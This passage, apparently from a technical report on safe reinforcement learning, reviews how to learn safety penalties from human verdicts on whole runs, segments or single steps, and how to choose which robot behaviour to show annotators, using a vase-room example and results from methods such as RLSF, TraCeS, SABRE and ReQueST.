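Hitting a vase is more like hitting an obstacle in the Goal task than crossing a boundary in the Circle task, because the contact is brief and most of the run is harmless. The good results with trajectory labels are therefore weaker evidence that these labels would work for household side effects than the number of successful tasks suggests. They are more relevant to harm that lasts for many steps, such as driving too fast or staying in a room where the robot isn't wanted.

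### What carries over from multiple-instance learning

Learning from verdicts on whole runs is an example of *multiple-instance learning*, in which labels apply to bags of items and a bag is positive if at least one of its items is. Here the bag is a run, the items are its steps, and a positive label is a rejection. The term comes from drug design, where an experiment shows whether a molecule binds to a target but not which of its many shapes did so.

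In *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (1998), Blum and Kalai showed that this problem reduces to learning from individual items with one-sided label noise. RLSF's copied labels have this kind of noise, since only harmless steps are mislabeled. The reduction assumes that the items in every bag are drawn independently from the same distribution, but a robot's steps are not independent, because each starts where the last one ended.

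Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, dropped the independence assumption and proved that the number of labels needed to learn to classify bags grows only logarithmically with bag size. If the requirement were proportional to the logarithm, runs of 1,000 steps would need only about 1.6 times as many verdicts as runs of 70. But this result is about predicting verdicts on new runs, and a penalty function needs verdicts on individual steps. Sabato and Tishby point out that bag labels aren't always enough to learn to classify single items. If every bag contains both a positive and a negative item, as happens with the untrained driving policy, every bag is labeled positive and the labels can't show which items are which.

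*Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2014) contains the result closest to RLSF. Doran and Ray allow the items in a bag to depend on one another, but require every negative item to appear in negative bags at least some minimum share of the time. In one of their examples, a learner has to find images of spoons, and every image with a spoon also contains a fork. If forks never appear without spoons, the learner can't tell which object matters. The same problem arises if a robot crosses a certain rug only on its way to hitting the vase. RLSF's safety guarantee holds without Doran and Ray's condition because it permits the learner to penalize the rug, but learning an accurate penalty requires the condition.

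Doran and Ray prove that, under this condition, a learner trained on copied labels can rank items correctly given enough data, even if it classifies many of them wrongly. In one simulation, each negative item had a correct label only 10% of the time. A standard classifier could still rank a random positive item above a random negative one at least 95% of the time, but it never classified more than 50.2% of items correctly. They found a similar pattern in 12 sets of images, where learners trained on copied labels classified items poorly compared with methods designed for bags but ranked them as well as the best methods did.

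RLSF's mistakes in the vase room are also classification errors. Its estimates are in the right order, with 0 for driving into the vase, 0.3 for the spot beside it and 0.65 for the open floor, and any cutoff between 0 and 0.3 would separate the harmful step from the harmless ones. Doran and Ray's remedy is to choose the classifier that agrees with every negative label and contradicts as few positive labels as possible. For a robot, this would classify any step that has ever appeared in an accepted run as harmless.

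This remedy works poorly when the annotator misses harm, because a single overlooked collision would permanently mark driving into the vase as harmless. If the owner overlooks two of the seven collisions, the estimates become 0.29 for the vase, 0.5 for the spot and 0.75 for the floor. A cutoff of 0.2 would then let the robot break vases, while RLSF's cutoff of 0.5 happens to classify all three correctly. A good cutoff depends on how often harmless steps appear in accepted runs and how often the annotator misses harm. A few labels on single steps could help a designer set it.

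Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, found another problem with the original likelihood, which they call *noisy-or*. They trained speech recognizers on labels that listed the sounds in each recording but not when they occurred. With noisy-or, a recognizer could fit a label by giving the sound a small probability in every frame. In one recording of 130 frames, a probability of about 0.02 per frame produced 0.93 for the whole recording, so training did little to make the recognizer locate the sound. In the vase room, a learner could similarly fit the rejection of a 70-step run by giving every step a 4% chance of being harmful, since the chance of at least one harmful step would be 94%.

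Their alternative, *max pooling*, scores a recording by the frame with the highest probability, so small probabilities can't add up. Its error rate on speech sounds was 40.7%, compared with 91.5% for noisy-or and 14.9% for a system that was also given the order of the sounds. In a test with traffic and warning noises, max pooling and noisy-or identified which noises a recording contained equally well, but max pooling was better at locating them. A learner may therefore predict the owner's verdicts well but identify the steps that caused them poorly.

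### Comparing sets of runs, or learning no penalty

Some later methods need even less labeling. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts with a few rejected trajectories and a large unlabeled collection of both acceptable and unacceptable ones. Accident records could supply the rejected trajectories without extra annotation. Each bag is a set of trajectories, and the learner adjusts the cost of each step until a bag of rejected trajectories has a higher average cost than an unlabeled bag. If half of the unlabeled trajectories are acceptable, an unlabeled bag of five contains at least one acceptable trajectory 97% of the time.

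Steps that are equally common in both bags cancel out, so crossing the open floor gets no penalty. The spot beside the vase would still get one if it were more common in rejected runs. Burnwal and colleagues report that, in simulation, their method's median safety performance was 3.7 times better than that of the best rival. *OSIL* (2026) also learns a penalty for each step from rejected trajectories, and trains its network to represent steps from the same trajectory similarly.

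Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, do not use a penalty function, because its errors can accumulate over long runs. They train the policy directly on safe-or-unsafe labels for segments and people's preferences between pairs of segments. They tested the method with simulated and human feedback, and report that it outperformed methods given the true reward and penalty.

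Credit assignment remains a problem for this method because an unsafe label makes every action in the segment less likely, including the harmless ones. Safe segments that contain the same actions must offset this, much as they do in RLSF. The method also learns no penalty function that could be transferred to a different robot, so that robot would need to learn its own policy from the labels.

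## How long a stretch of behavior one label should cover

A label can cover more than one step but less than a whole run. Du and colleagues study these intermediate lengths by cutting each run of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and giving the learner one label per segment. Setting $m=1$ gives trajectory labels, which cover the whole run, and setting $m=H$ gives one label per step. The researchers measure learning by *regret*, the total reward the agent loses over $K$ runs compared with the best policy.

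### Yes-or-no answers and sums

In one version of the model, the annotator approves or rejects each segment. The probability of approval is

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $x$ is the total reward in the segment. This curve is steep near zero and almost flat far from it, so a long segment with a large total gets nearly the same answer whether or not one of its steps was bad.

Suppose each harmless step in the vase room has a reward of 0.1 and a breakage has a reward of −1. A clean 70-step run totals 7, and the annotator approves it 99.9% of the time. A run with one broken vase totals 5.9, and the annotator approves it 99.7% of the time. A clean ten-step segment totals 1 and is approved 73% of the time, while a segment with one broken vase totals −0.1 and is approved 48% of the time. Telling the two cases apart takes about 160 times as many labels with whole runs as with ten-step segments.

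Du and colleagues prove that the regret of their algorithm is at most a polynomial multiplied by

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, that one step can have. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential factor. For any constant $c_0$ between 0 and ½, and enough runs, there are problems on which every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

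$$\exp\left(\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-c_0\right)\frac{H r_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{|S||A|mK}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. In their simulations, runs had 100 steps and $r_{\max}$ was 0.5. The exponential factor in the upper bound is then about 70 billion for one label per run, 12 for ten segments and 1.3 for single steps. The $\sqrt{m}$ in the lower bound works in the opposite direction, but it grows only tenfold over the same range. The simulated regret also fell rapidly as the number of segments increased.

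In the other version, the annotator reports the total reward in each segment, with some random noise from every step. The number of segments, $m$, then hardly matters, since it appears in neither the upper nor the lower bound on regret. Du and colleagues' algorithm has regret at most of the order of $|S||A|\sqrt{HK}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can guarantee less than the order of $\sqrt{|S||A|HK}$.

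Shorter segments provide more reports, but each report contains evidence about fewer steps. When the reports are sums and the aim is to predict the total for a whole run, these two effects cancel. For example, if the noise in each step has a variance of 1, one report on a 70-step run has a variance of 70. Seven reports on ten-step segments have a variance of 10 each, and their sum also has a variance of 70. Yes-or-no answers can't be combined this way, because seven approvals aren't enough to work out how good the run was in total.

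Changing the question may therefore be an alternative to shortening the segments. In the vase room, an annotator could count the broken vases. When 10% of steps are harmful, a count for a 70-step run provides about 3.4 bits, compared with less than 0.01 for a yes-or-no verdict. If counting takes no longer than the 35 seconds assumed for a verdict, it yields 5.8 bits per minute, similar to the rates for state and segment labels. When 1% of steps are harmful, counting raises the information per run from 1.0 to 1.6 bits. Counts work less well if some breakages matter more than others, because the annotator needs a common scale for them.

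The yes-or-no model also differs from a safety verdict, because in the model enough good steps can outweigh a broken vase. The exponential factor describes the worst case, in which rewards over a long segment add up to a large total. If $r_{\max}$ is 0.01, the factor for a 70-step run is 1.4, so cutting the run into segments helps little. This fits the earlier calculation, which showed that a whole-run verdict can be highly informative when harm is rare.

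### Equal and unequal segments

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend these results to environments with too many states to list. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, so regret grows with the number of features instead of the number of states. With known dynamics, the lower bounds on regret are of order $e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}\,d\sqrt{Km}$ for yes-or-no answers and $d\sqrt{HK}$ for sums. Using more segments again helps a great deal with yes-or-no answers but little with sums. The same pattern holds when the learner must also discover how its actions change the environment.

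They then let the algorithm look at each finished run and decide where to cut it. For a run cut into segments of lengths $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_m$, the dominant part of their regret bound depends on

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(e^{\ell_i r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell_i r_{\max}}\right)$$

Lengthening one segment raises this sum far more than shortening the others lowers it. With $r_{\max}=0.5$, splitting 24 steps into four segments of six gives a sum of 89, while three segments of three and one of fifteen give 1,830. This part of the bound grows with the square root of the sum, so the uneven split makes it about 4.5 times as large. Equal segments minimize the sum, and they also had the lowest regret in simulations with 24-step runs.

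Liu and colleagues leave open whether a different algorithm or analysis could benefit from unequal segments. Their bound depends on the largest reward a step could have, even if the learner already knows that most steps are harmless. Suppose a 70-step run starts with 60 steps across empty floor, each with a 0.1% chance of harm, and ends with 10 steps among vases, each with a 5% chance. If annotators reject any segment that contains harm, their verdicts on two 35-step halves carry 1.2 bits in total. Splitting the run after step 65 instead raises the total to 1.6 bits, because both segments then have a substantial chance of rejection.

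*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies factory inspection in processes with many stages and a test at the end. Each stage reduces the detectable difference between good and bad earlier work by a factor $\eta$, so evidence about a stage shrinks exponentially with the number of stages between it and the test. A checkpoint restarts this decay. If $\eta$ is the same throughout, equally spaced checkpoints are best for the stage that is hardest to judge. Otherwise, inspectors should put more checkpoints where the evidence fades fastest.

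In Emadi's examples, the number of stages over which final tests remain useful is roughly

$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

where $n$ is the number of tested items and $\Delta^2$ is the strength of the signal. With 10,000 silicon wafers, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta=0.85$, this gives 47 stages, so a 50-stage process needs a checkpoint. Doubling the distance without one would take 20 million wafers.

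Even when damage is permanent, like a broken vase, later harm can hide an earlier step's effect on the label. If a run is clean so far, a harmful step guarantees rejection, while a harmless one leads to rejection only if a later step does harm. A harmful step therefore raises the chance of rejection by the probability that the rest of the run is clean. If 1% of steps are harmful, that probability is 0.61 with 50 steps remaining and 0.00004 with 999 remaining. Checkpoints every 20 steps keep it above 0.8.

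### When whole-run labels are nearly as good

Researchers who train language models to reason call step-by-step labels *process supervision* and whole-run labels *outcome supervision*. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome supervision is no harder statistically, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the length of the run. Their learner receives a fixed collection of runs with the exact total reward $R$ of each. It then looks for rewards on single steps that add up to these totals:

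$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{(\tau,R)} \left(\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} r(s,a) - R\right)^2$$

With $n$ runs, the error in the predicted total for a new policy is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the collected runs did.

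$C$ concerns single steps rather than whole routes. Suppose a corridor has 70 positions, and a robot can pass each one on the left or the right. If the data come from random choices, any particular route appears on average once in $2^{70}$ runs, or about $10^{21}$. But at each position, half the runs pass on the left and half on the right, so $C$ is only 2.

Jia and colleagues show that a learner that gets the totals right can't often be overrating early steps and underrating later ones by the same amount. Many runs pass through the same state, and what follows that state doesn't depend on how the robot got there. Errors that canceled in one combination of beginning and ending would show up in another, so the learner has to get both parts nearly right.

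The polynomial factors can still be large. To keep this bound constant, the number of runs has to grow with $H^3$, which means about 2,900 times as many runs when their length increases from 70 to 1,000 steps. Jia and colleagues leave removing such factors to further research.

Safety verdicts don't fit the assumption that the label is a sum. Suppose one run breaks vase A, another breaks vase B and a third breaks both. The owner rejects all three, and the learner records each rejection as a total penalty of 1. Its best fit gives each vase a penalty of ⅔, so the predicted total is too low for the first two runs and too high, at 4/3, for the third. Emadi also warns against adding up scores when every step must be correct. A 100-step process with 99% accuracy per step gets an average score of 99 out of 100, but completes all its steps correctly only 37% of the time.

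Jia and colleagues extend their proof to the case where the learner sees only which of two runs the annotator prefers. The bound then includes a factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible totals. This factor is about 7 when $V$ is 1 and 110,000 when $V$ is 5. As in the model of Du and colleagues, a yes-or-no answer gives the learner little information when the totals can be large.

Coverage may also be poor. A robot's route to a position in the vase room usually doesn't matter afterward, so many runs share the same states. For a language model, the state normally includes everything written so far, so different histories never lead to the same state. Coverage of single steps is then no better than coverage of whole runs, and $C$ can grow exponentially with length. Emadi gives this as the reason the equivalence doesn't apply to long chains of reasoning.

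The proof also assumes that the true reward is among the learner's candidates. This assumption fails if the learner's inputs don't show whether a vase stands on carpet, or if harm depends on how often the robot has already nudged a chair.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that collect their own runs. Whole-run rewards still suffice for efficient learning if a suitable spread of data could cover all the policies under consideration. But they construct a problem with only two steps and known dynamics in which the number of samples needed with whole-run rewards grows exponentially with the number of features $d$. With a reward for each step, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. They also show that fitting the rewards first and planning exploration afterward can leave the agent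 stuck collecting no useful data, so their algorithm chooses rewards and plans together.

If a simulator is available, a learner can estimate the effect of one step by restarting from it many times and comparing the final outcomes. Jia and colleagues prove that an action's *advantage*, which is how much better it turns out than the policy's average from the same state, can serve as a reward for that step. But each restart's outcome has to be judged, and restarts from the same point tend to have similar outcomes. Emadi calculates that if the pairwise correlation between outcomes is 0.1, any number of restarts gives at most as much information as 10 independent ones.

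### A chance of acceptance that can only fall

Low and colleagues designed TraCeS for yes-or-no verdicts instead of sums. It uses the product of per-step chances described earlier, but applies it to every part of the run up to a step $t$:

$$\hat P(\text{acceptable through step } t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \hat P_k^{\Delta}, \qquad 0 \le \hat P_k^{\Delta} \le 1$$

Each factor is the fraction of the previous chance that remains after step $k$. Training fits these products to the annotator's verdicts at the checkpoints. No factor can exceed 1, so the estimate can never rise, which matches the assumption that violations are permanent.

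The cost of each step is the negative logarithm of its factor, $\tilde C_k = -\ln \hat P_k^{\Delta}$. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the chances, so an ordinary constrained learner can use them. To have a share $d$ of runs accepted, the learner keeps the average total cost below $-\ln d$, which is 0.105 for the main experiments, where $d$ is 90%.

Suppose the estimator gives a factor of 0.999 to every harmless step in the vase room and 0.05 to driving into the vase. A clean 70-step run has a total cost of 0.07, within the limit. A run with one collision has a cost of 3.07 and an estimated 4.7% chance of acceptance. Small errors matter more in longer runs, since 1,000 harmless steps at 0.999 would have a total cost of 1.0, almost ten times the limit.

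The limit is also stricter than it looks. Keeping the average logarithm above $\ln d$ guarantees that the average chance is above $d$, but many policies with an average chance above $d$ don't meet the limit. TraCeS caps the cost of a step at 7. If each bad run contained one step at that maximum and every other step had a cost of zero, a policy could meet the limit only if at most 1.5% of its runs were bad, instead of 10%.

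The estimator keeps a summary of the run so far, so it can penalize the same action differently at different times. It could give no penalty for the first nudge of a chair and a large one for the nudge that blocks the doorway. A penalty based only on the current state and action can't do this. The policy receives the same summary and can adjust its behavior.

But with the product, once the estimated chance of acceptance is close to zero, further harm has no effect on the verdict, so the remaining steps add almost no penalty. A robot that has broken one vase then has no reason to avoid breaking another. This is a reasonable model of an owner who only wants to know whether a run was acceptable, but not of one who cares about each broken vase.

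Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks. A script marked a run as unacceptable from the moment its total cost passed 25. It labeled the run every 20 steps on eight tasks and every 5 steps on the other four, which had shorter runs. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was at most 25.

| Method | What the learner knew | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
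| Standard constrained learner | Cost and limit | 7 of 12 |
| RLSF | Limit only | 7 of 8 |
| Simple cost-and-limit estimator | Neither | 5 of 12 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 12 of 12 |

On every task, TraCeS also earned at least 78% of the return of the standard learner that was given the cost. It used verdicts on about 2,600 to 8,800 runs per task, after initial training on an existing collection of labeled runs. With only 1,000 further runs, it still stayed within the limit on all 12 tasks, though its return on Walker2d fell from 2,211 to 1,657. The reported costs are averages, and some were close to 25, so they don't show whether 90% of individual runs were acceptable.

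### Fewer checkpoints

Low and colleagues also varied the distance between checkpoints on four tasks with 1,000-step runs. On two of these tasks, they tested giving a verdict only at the end of the run. The table shows return and cost, with a cost limit of 25. The hours are this report's estimates, not the study's, and are based on the vase-room timings of 30 seconds to watch 70 steps and 5 seconds per answer.

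| Labels | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Assumed hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 steps, 1,000 runs | 2,522 / 16.3 | 2,086 / 21.3 | 1,426 / 18.0 | 1,657 / 22.6 | 189 |
| Every 40 steps, 1,000 runs | 2,767 / 14.3 | 2,131 / 28.3 | 1,505 / 24.5 | 1,398 / 29.6 | 154 |
| Every 100 steps, 1,000 runs | 2,803 / 14.0 | 1,991 / 22.6 | 1,502 / 26.3 | 1,380 / 28.0 | 133 |
| End only, 5,000 runs | 2,519 / 16.6 | 1,530 / 50.8 | Not tested | Not tested | 602 |

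On Walker2d, wider spacing lowered return and led the policy to exceed the safety limit. Ant did slightly better with fewer labels. Low and colleagues suggest that good behavior on Walker2d lies close to the limit, so a small error about which steps caused a violation changes the policy, while good behavior on Ant lies further from it.

When labels were given only at the end, HalfCheetah's average cost was twice the limit. The standard deviation across training runs was 51.6, which suggests that some training runs succeeded and others failed badly. The end-only labels would also have taken the most human time, because there were five times as many runs to watch. Placing checkpoints every 100 steps instead of every 20 removes 80% of the answers annotators give but only 30% of their assumed time.

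Low and colleagues also ran a small test with a human annotator. The HalfCheetah robot had to stay upright for 150 steps, and the annotator rejected any run in which it fell. They trained each method three times, using 100 labeled runs each time. The annotator then judged ten new runs from each training without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 66.7% of runs with TraCeS, 50.0% with RLSF and 33.3% with the simple estimator.

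These percentages are 20, 15 and 10 successes out of 30. The standard deviations between trainings were 17.0, 8.2 and 26.2 percentage points, so the lead over RLSF could easily be chance. The test does show that a person's verdicts on whole runs can train the estimator, at least for a failure as obvious as a fall. At the vase-room timings, 100 such verdicts would take about two hours.

### One mark at the moment of failure

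Checkpoints every 20 steps give 50 labels for a 1,000-step run, or 50,000 for 1,000 runs. If violations are irreversible, most of these labels are predictable from the others, because each run gets a series of acceptances followed by a series of rejections, and only the point of change varies. There are 51 possible patterns, including no rejections, so the 50 labels carry at most 5.7 bits of information, and an annotator can supply all of them by marking the moment of failure.

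Suppose half of all runs fail, with the failure equally likely at every step. The checkpoint labels then carry 3.8 bits per run, 1 bit for whether the run failed and 2.8 for when. A perfectly timed mark would carry 6.0 bits. People's marks, with a standard deviation of 3.5 steps based on the video annotators' marks described earlier, would carry about 4.1 bits.

| What the annotator does | Bits per run | Seconds per run | Bits per minute | Hours for 1,000 runs |
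|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end and gives one verdict | 1.0 | 434 | 0.14 | 120 |
| Answers all 50 checkpoint questions | 3.8 | 679 | 0.34 | 189 |
| Answers checkpoint questions until the first rejection | 3.8 | 512 | 0.45 | 142 |
| Marks the failure and stops watching | 4.1 | 326 | 0.75 | 91 |

The mark gives slightly more information than the 50 answers and takes less than half the time. An annotator who is already watching to give a single verdict can press a key when a vase breaks with almost no extra effort, which adds about 3 bits to the verdict's 1 bit.

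If the damage stays visible, the annotator doesn't have to watch the run. They can look at the final frame and, if the vase is broken, use binary splitting on single frames instead of clips. At 5 seconds per frame, this takes 19 seconds per run on average and finds the right 20-step interval, for a rate of about 12 bits per minute. All 1,000 runs would take five and a half hours. For a software agent, the annotator can check saved copies of the files to find the first copy in which something is missing. The method doesn't work for harm that leaves no trace, such as frightening a cat.

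Small timing errors matter little. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3.5 steps, a mark falls in the wrong 20-step interval about 14% of the time, and usually only one of the 50 labels is then wrong. People also tend to press a key late, but a designer can measure the average delay and subtract it.

Missing the failure altogether is worse, because if the vase breaks halfway through the run, about 25 labels are wrong together. Separate checkpoint questions give the annotator more chances to notice the broken vase, so the extra answers have some use. Low and colleagues tested mistaken labels, but flipped each one independently. With 20% flipped, Hopper's average cost rose from 18.0 to 49.0, while Ant stayed within the limit. Those results may not apply to a missed failure, which produces a consistent but wrong series of answers.

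An owner who cares about every breakage could keep watching and mark each one. These marks would give both a verdict and a count for segments of any length, without assuming that violations are irreversible. Watching to the end takes 429 seconds plus the time to make the marks, which is still less time than answering 50 questions if there are few breakages.

Marks are hardest to give when no single event makes a run unacceptable. On HalfCheetah, the script's limit corresponded to exceeding a set speed for more than 25 of 1,000 steps, and a person watching the video could hardly say when that happened. The test with human annotators used falls instead. If a robot gradually pushes a chair into a doorway, an annotator could more easily say at each checkpoint whether the doorway was blocked than pick the nudge that blocked it.

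## Selecting which states and trajectories to send to annotators

A robot in training produces far more behavior than anyone can watch. In the experiments by Chirra and colleagues, two other methods had every run labeled, around 10,000 per task, while RLSF needed fewer labels. *Active selection* means letting the learner choose which states or trajectories the human labels. Since the value of information is usually too hard to compute, practical methods use simpler criteria, such as disagreement between candidate safety rules, unfamiliar states or uncertainty about the cost.

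### Asking only where candidate rules disagree

SABRE, the algorithm in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022), starts with a set of candidate safety rules, each of which classifies every action in every state as safe or unsafe. Each label eliminates the rules that contradict it. SABRE sends an action to the annotator only if the remaining rules don't all classify it the same way.

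Suppose a robot starts each run at a random point in a 10-meter corridor that ends at a vase. Driving fast is safe only if the robot starts far enough away to brake, and each candidate rule sets a different minimum distance. The first run starts 7 meters from the vase. The robot stays still, then asks whether driving fast from there would have been safe. The owner says yes, so every start beyond 7 meters is safe too. The next run starts at 2 meters, and the owner says no. From then on, the robot drives fast if it starts beyond 7 meters, and asks only about starts between 2 and 7.

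If the true minimum is 5 meters and the owner answers after every run, the averages are:

| Runs | Stretch still uncertain | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 m | 4.5 |
| 100 | 20 cm | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 2 cm | 13.6 |
| 10,000 | 2 mm | 18.2 |

Ten times the precision takes ten times as many runs but fewer than five extra questions, because most new runs start where the answer is already known. Bennett and colleagues prove a similar result for general environments. Apart from smaller logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most of the order of

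$$A\,H^2\,d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{VC}\,\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $\epsilon$ is how far the final policy may fall short of the best safe one, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ is the length of a run. The other three terms measure the complexity of the problem: how many policies it takes to cover the places a safe robot can reach ($d_\Pi$), how slowly disagreement shrinks as the rules become more alike ($d_\theta$), and how flexible the set of rules is ($d_{VC}$). The bound on the number of runs grows with $H^4/\epsilon$ or faster. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore triples the bound on labels but raises the bound on runs at least a hundredfold.

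SABRE temporarily replaces the robot's task reward with a reward for reaching uncertain states, but the robot may only use policies that are safe under every remaining rule. Once few uncertain states are left within reach, the robot learns its task under the same restriction.

With SABRE, the robot never takes an unsafe action in training if it has a policy known to be safe (such as standing still), the labels are correct, and the true rule is among the candidates. This makes SABRE attractive for avoiding irreversible side effects. Guaranteeing a near-optimal policy also requires a reinforcement learning algorithm that can optimize any reward within the permitted policies.

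Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulated environment with five steps per run and four actions. The agent could learn the safety rule quickly on a low-reward path or slowly on a high-reward one. SABRE explored the low-reward path first and ended with a near-optimal policy after 7,000 runs. It took no unsafe actions and queried about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard learner reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions.

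The guarantee fails if the set of rules is too narrow. Suppose a glass cabinet stands 9 meters from the vase and the robot would knock it over by driving fast there. No candidate rule allows for a second danger zone, so once the owner approves driving fast at 7 meters, the robot treats it as safe near the cabinet too and never asks, however many runs it makes. A single mistaken approval at 2 meters would be just as damaging, because it would eliminate the true rule. A more flexible set of rules could cover the danger near the cabinet, but it would leave more states in dispute and so require more labels.

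Checking for disagreement is also difficult when the rules are neural networks, since nobody can list every network that fits the labels. A common substitute is to train several networks and look for states where their predictions differ. Chirra and colleagues avoid this because of the computation it takes.

### Choosing unfamiliar runs

RLSF asks only about runs with enough unfamiliar states. Few states in a continuous environment ever repeat exactly, so Chirra and colleagues convert each state $s$ to a short code:

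$$\phi(s) = \operatorname{sgn}(As)$$

The matrix $A$ contains random numbers, and the code records only whether each entry of the product is positive or negative. Similar states tend to share a code, and longer codes distinguish states more finely. RLSF counts a state as novel if its code hasn't appeared in any labeled run, and sends every run with at least $e$ novel states to the annotator. The annotator receives fewer runs as the robot's behavior becomes familiar.

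Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with random sampling and with entropy sampling, which chooses the runs where the learner's estimates for individual steps are closest to even odds. They tried each alternative with a constant number of questions per round and with a number that decreased over time. Each method used about 2,000 queries. Entropy sampling did better than random sampling, and asking more questions early did better than spreading them evenly, but novelty sampling did best. These results are averages over only three training runs. In a separate check, the learner predicted labels less accurately on novel runs, which supports the idea that unfamiliar behavior is where it needs labels.

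A designer can't easily set the total amount of labeling in advance, because it depends on how much new behavior the robot produces. When Low and colleagues ran RLSF on eight tasks, it sent about 3,200 runs for labeling on one task and 15,200 on another.

Novelty is also a poor guide to whether a label will be useful. A robot in a newly furnished room would ask about many harmless runs. If it briefly bumped into a cat on a familiar route, that run might add only one novel state, and the robot might never ask about it. RLSF also counts only states, because counting state-action pairs worked worse, so an untried action in a familiar state doesn't count as novel. Different states can also share a code. For example, doubling every number in a state leaves the signs unchanged, so the code stays the same.

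### Choosing runs with an uncertain cost

TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, uses the learner's own uncertainty. Its network predicts a range of possible costs for each step instead of a single number. To score a run, TraCeS divides the standard deviation of the total cost by its mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \operatorname{Var}(\tilde C_t)}}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}(\tilde C_t)}$$

The method sends the highest-scoring runs to the annotator if their scores exceed a minimum, and retrains the network once it has selected at least 20 new runs. It needs one network instead of several.

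The following invented runs from the vase room show what kind of run the score favors. Each has 70 steps, and an ordinary step has a mean cost of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.001.

| Run | Mean total cost | Standard deviation | Score | Chance of acceptance at mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps only | 0.07 | 0.008 | 0.12 | 93% |
| One clear collision | 3.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 5% |
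| One doubtful step | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 46% |
| Ten doubtful steps | 7.06 | 2.21 | 0.31 | 0.1% |
| One cheap step with a very uncertain cost | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.27 | 92% |

The ordinary run and the clear collision, whose verdicts are easy to predict, get low scores. But dividing by a small mean exaggerates a small uncertainty, so the last run gets the highest score even though the owner would almost certainly accept it. The run with one doubtful step would be a better choice, since the owner is about equally likely to accept or reject it.

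Low and colleagues compared this rule with random choice on 12 tasks, with 1,000 labeled runs for each method. On two of them, Hopper and BallRun, TraCeS stayed within the cost limit of 25 with the rule but exceeded it with random choice. The average cost rose from 18.0 to 31.1 on Hopper and from 24.3 to 30.8 on BallRun. They suggest that early runs on these tasks can contain large, concentrated violations, so the choice of runs to show the annotator matters more.

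With eight training runs per method, the difference on Hopper is about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance, while the difference on BallRun is about 2.7. Selection also gave a higher return on 10 of the 12 tasks, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. On the other two, HalfCheetah and PointCircle2, random choice gave a higher return while staying within the limit. A designer who skipped selection would therefore have lost little on most of these tasks.

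### Generating behavior to label

Novelty sampling and TraCeS choose among runs the robot has already made, so a vase has to break before anyone can label the breakage. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead generate imaginary runs for people to label. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then searches for the run $\tau$ that maximizes

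$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful the run would be to label, $p$ is how likely the run is under the learned model, and a higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to realism. The method generates a run for each of four versions of $J$:

- *Uncertainty* finds runs on which several reward networks disagree.
- *High predicted reward* finds runs that the learner considers excellent, in case it is wrong.
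- *Low predicted reward* finds runs that it considers bad, which adds examples of rare unsafe states.
- *Novelty* finds runs that differ from those already labeled.

The annotator labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the final test. ReQueST had the annotator label imaginary positions inside the trap, learned to recognize all the unsafe states, and never entered the trap. Learners that used only labels from real training runs rarely came near the trap in training, so they didn't learn about it and fell into it 75% of the time in the test.

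Reddy and colleagues designed this test to have very different starting positions in training and deployment. When the learner faced the same conditions in both, imaginary runs worked no better than real ones and sometimes did worse. Generating imaginary runs is therefore most useful when the robot will encounter situations that are rare or dangerous in training.

The best version of $J$ also depended on the task. In a car-racing game, leaving out runs with low predicted reward hurt performance most, because the car rarely left the road unless the method searched for such cases. In the trap task, leaving out uncertain runs was the only omission that made a difference. All the labels came from scripts, which could judge even very unrealistic images. In the racing game, unrestricted searches produced incomprehensible runs, and the method worked best when it had to follow the learned model exactly.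 An owner shown a blurred shape that might be a broken vase would similarly struggle to give a useful answer.

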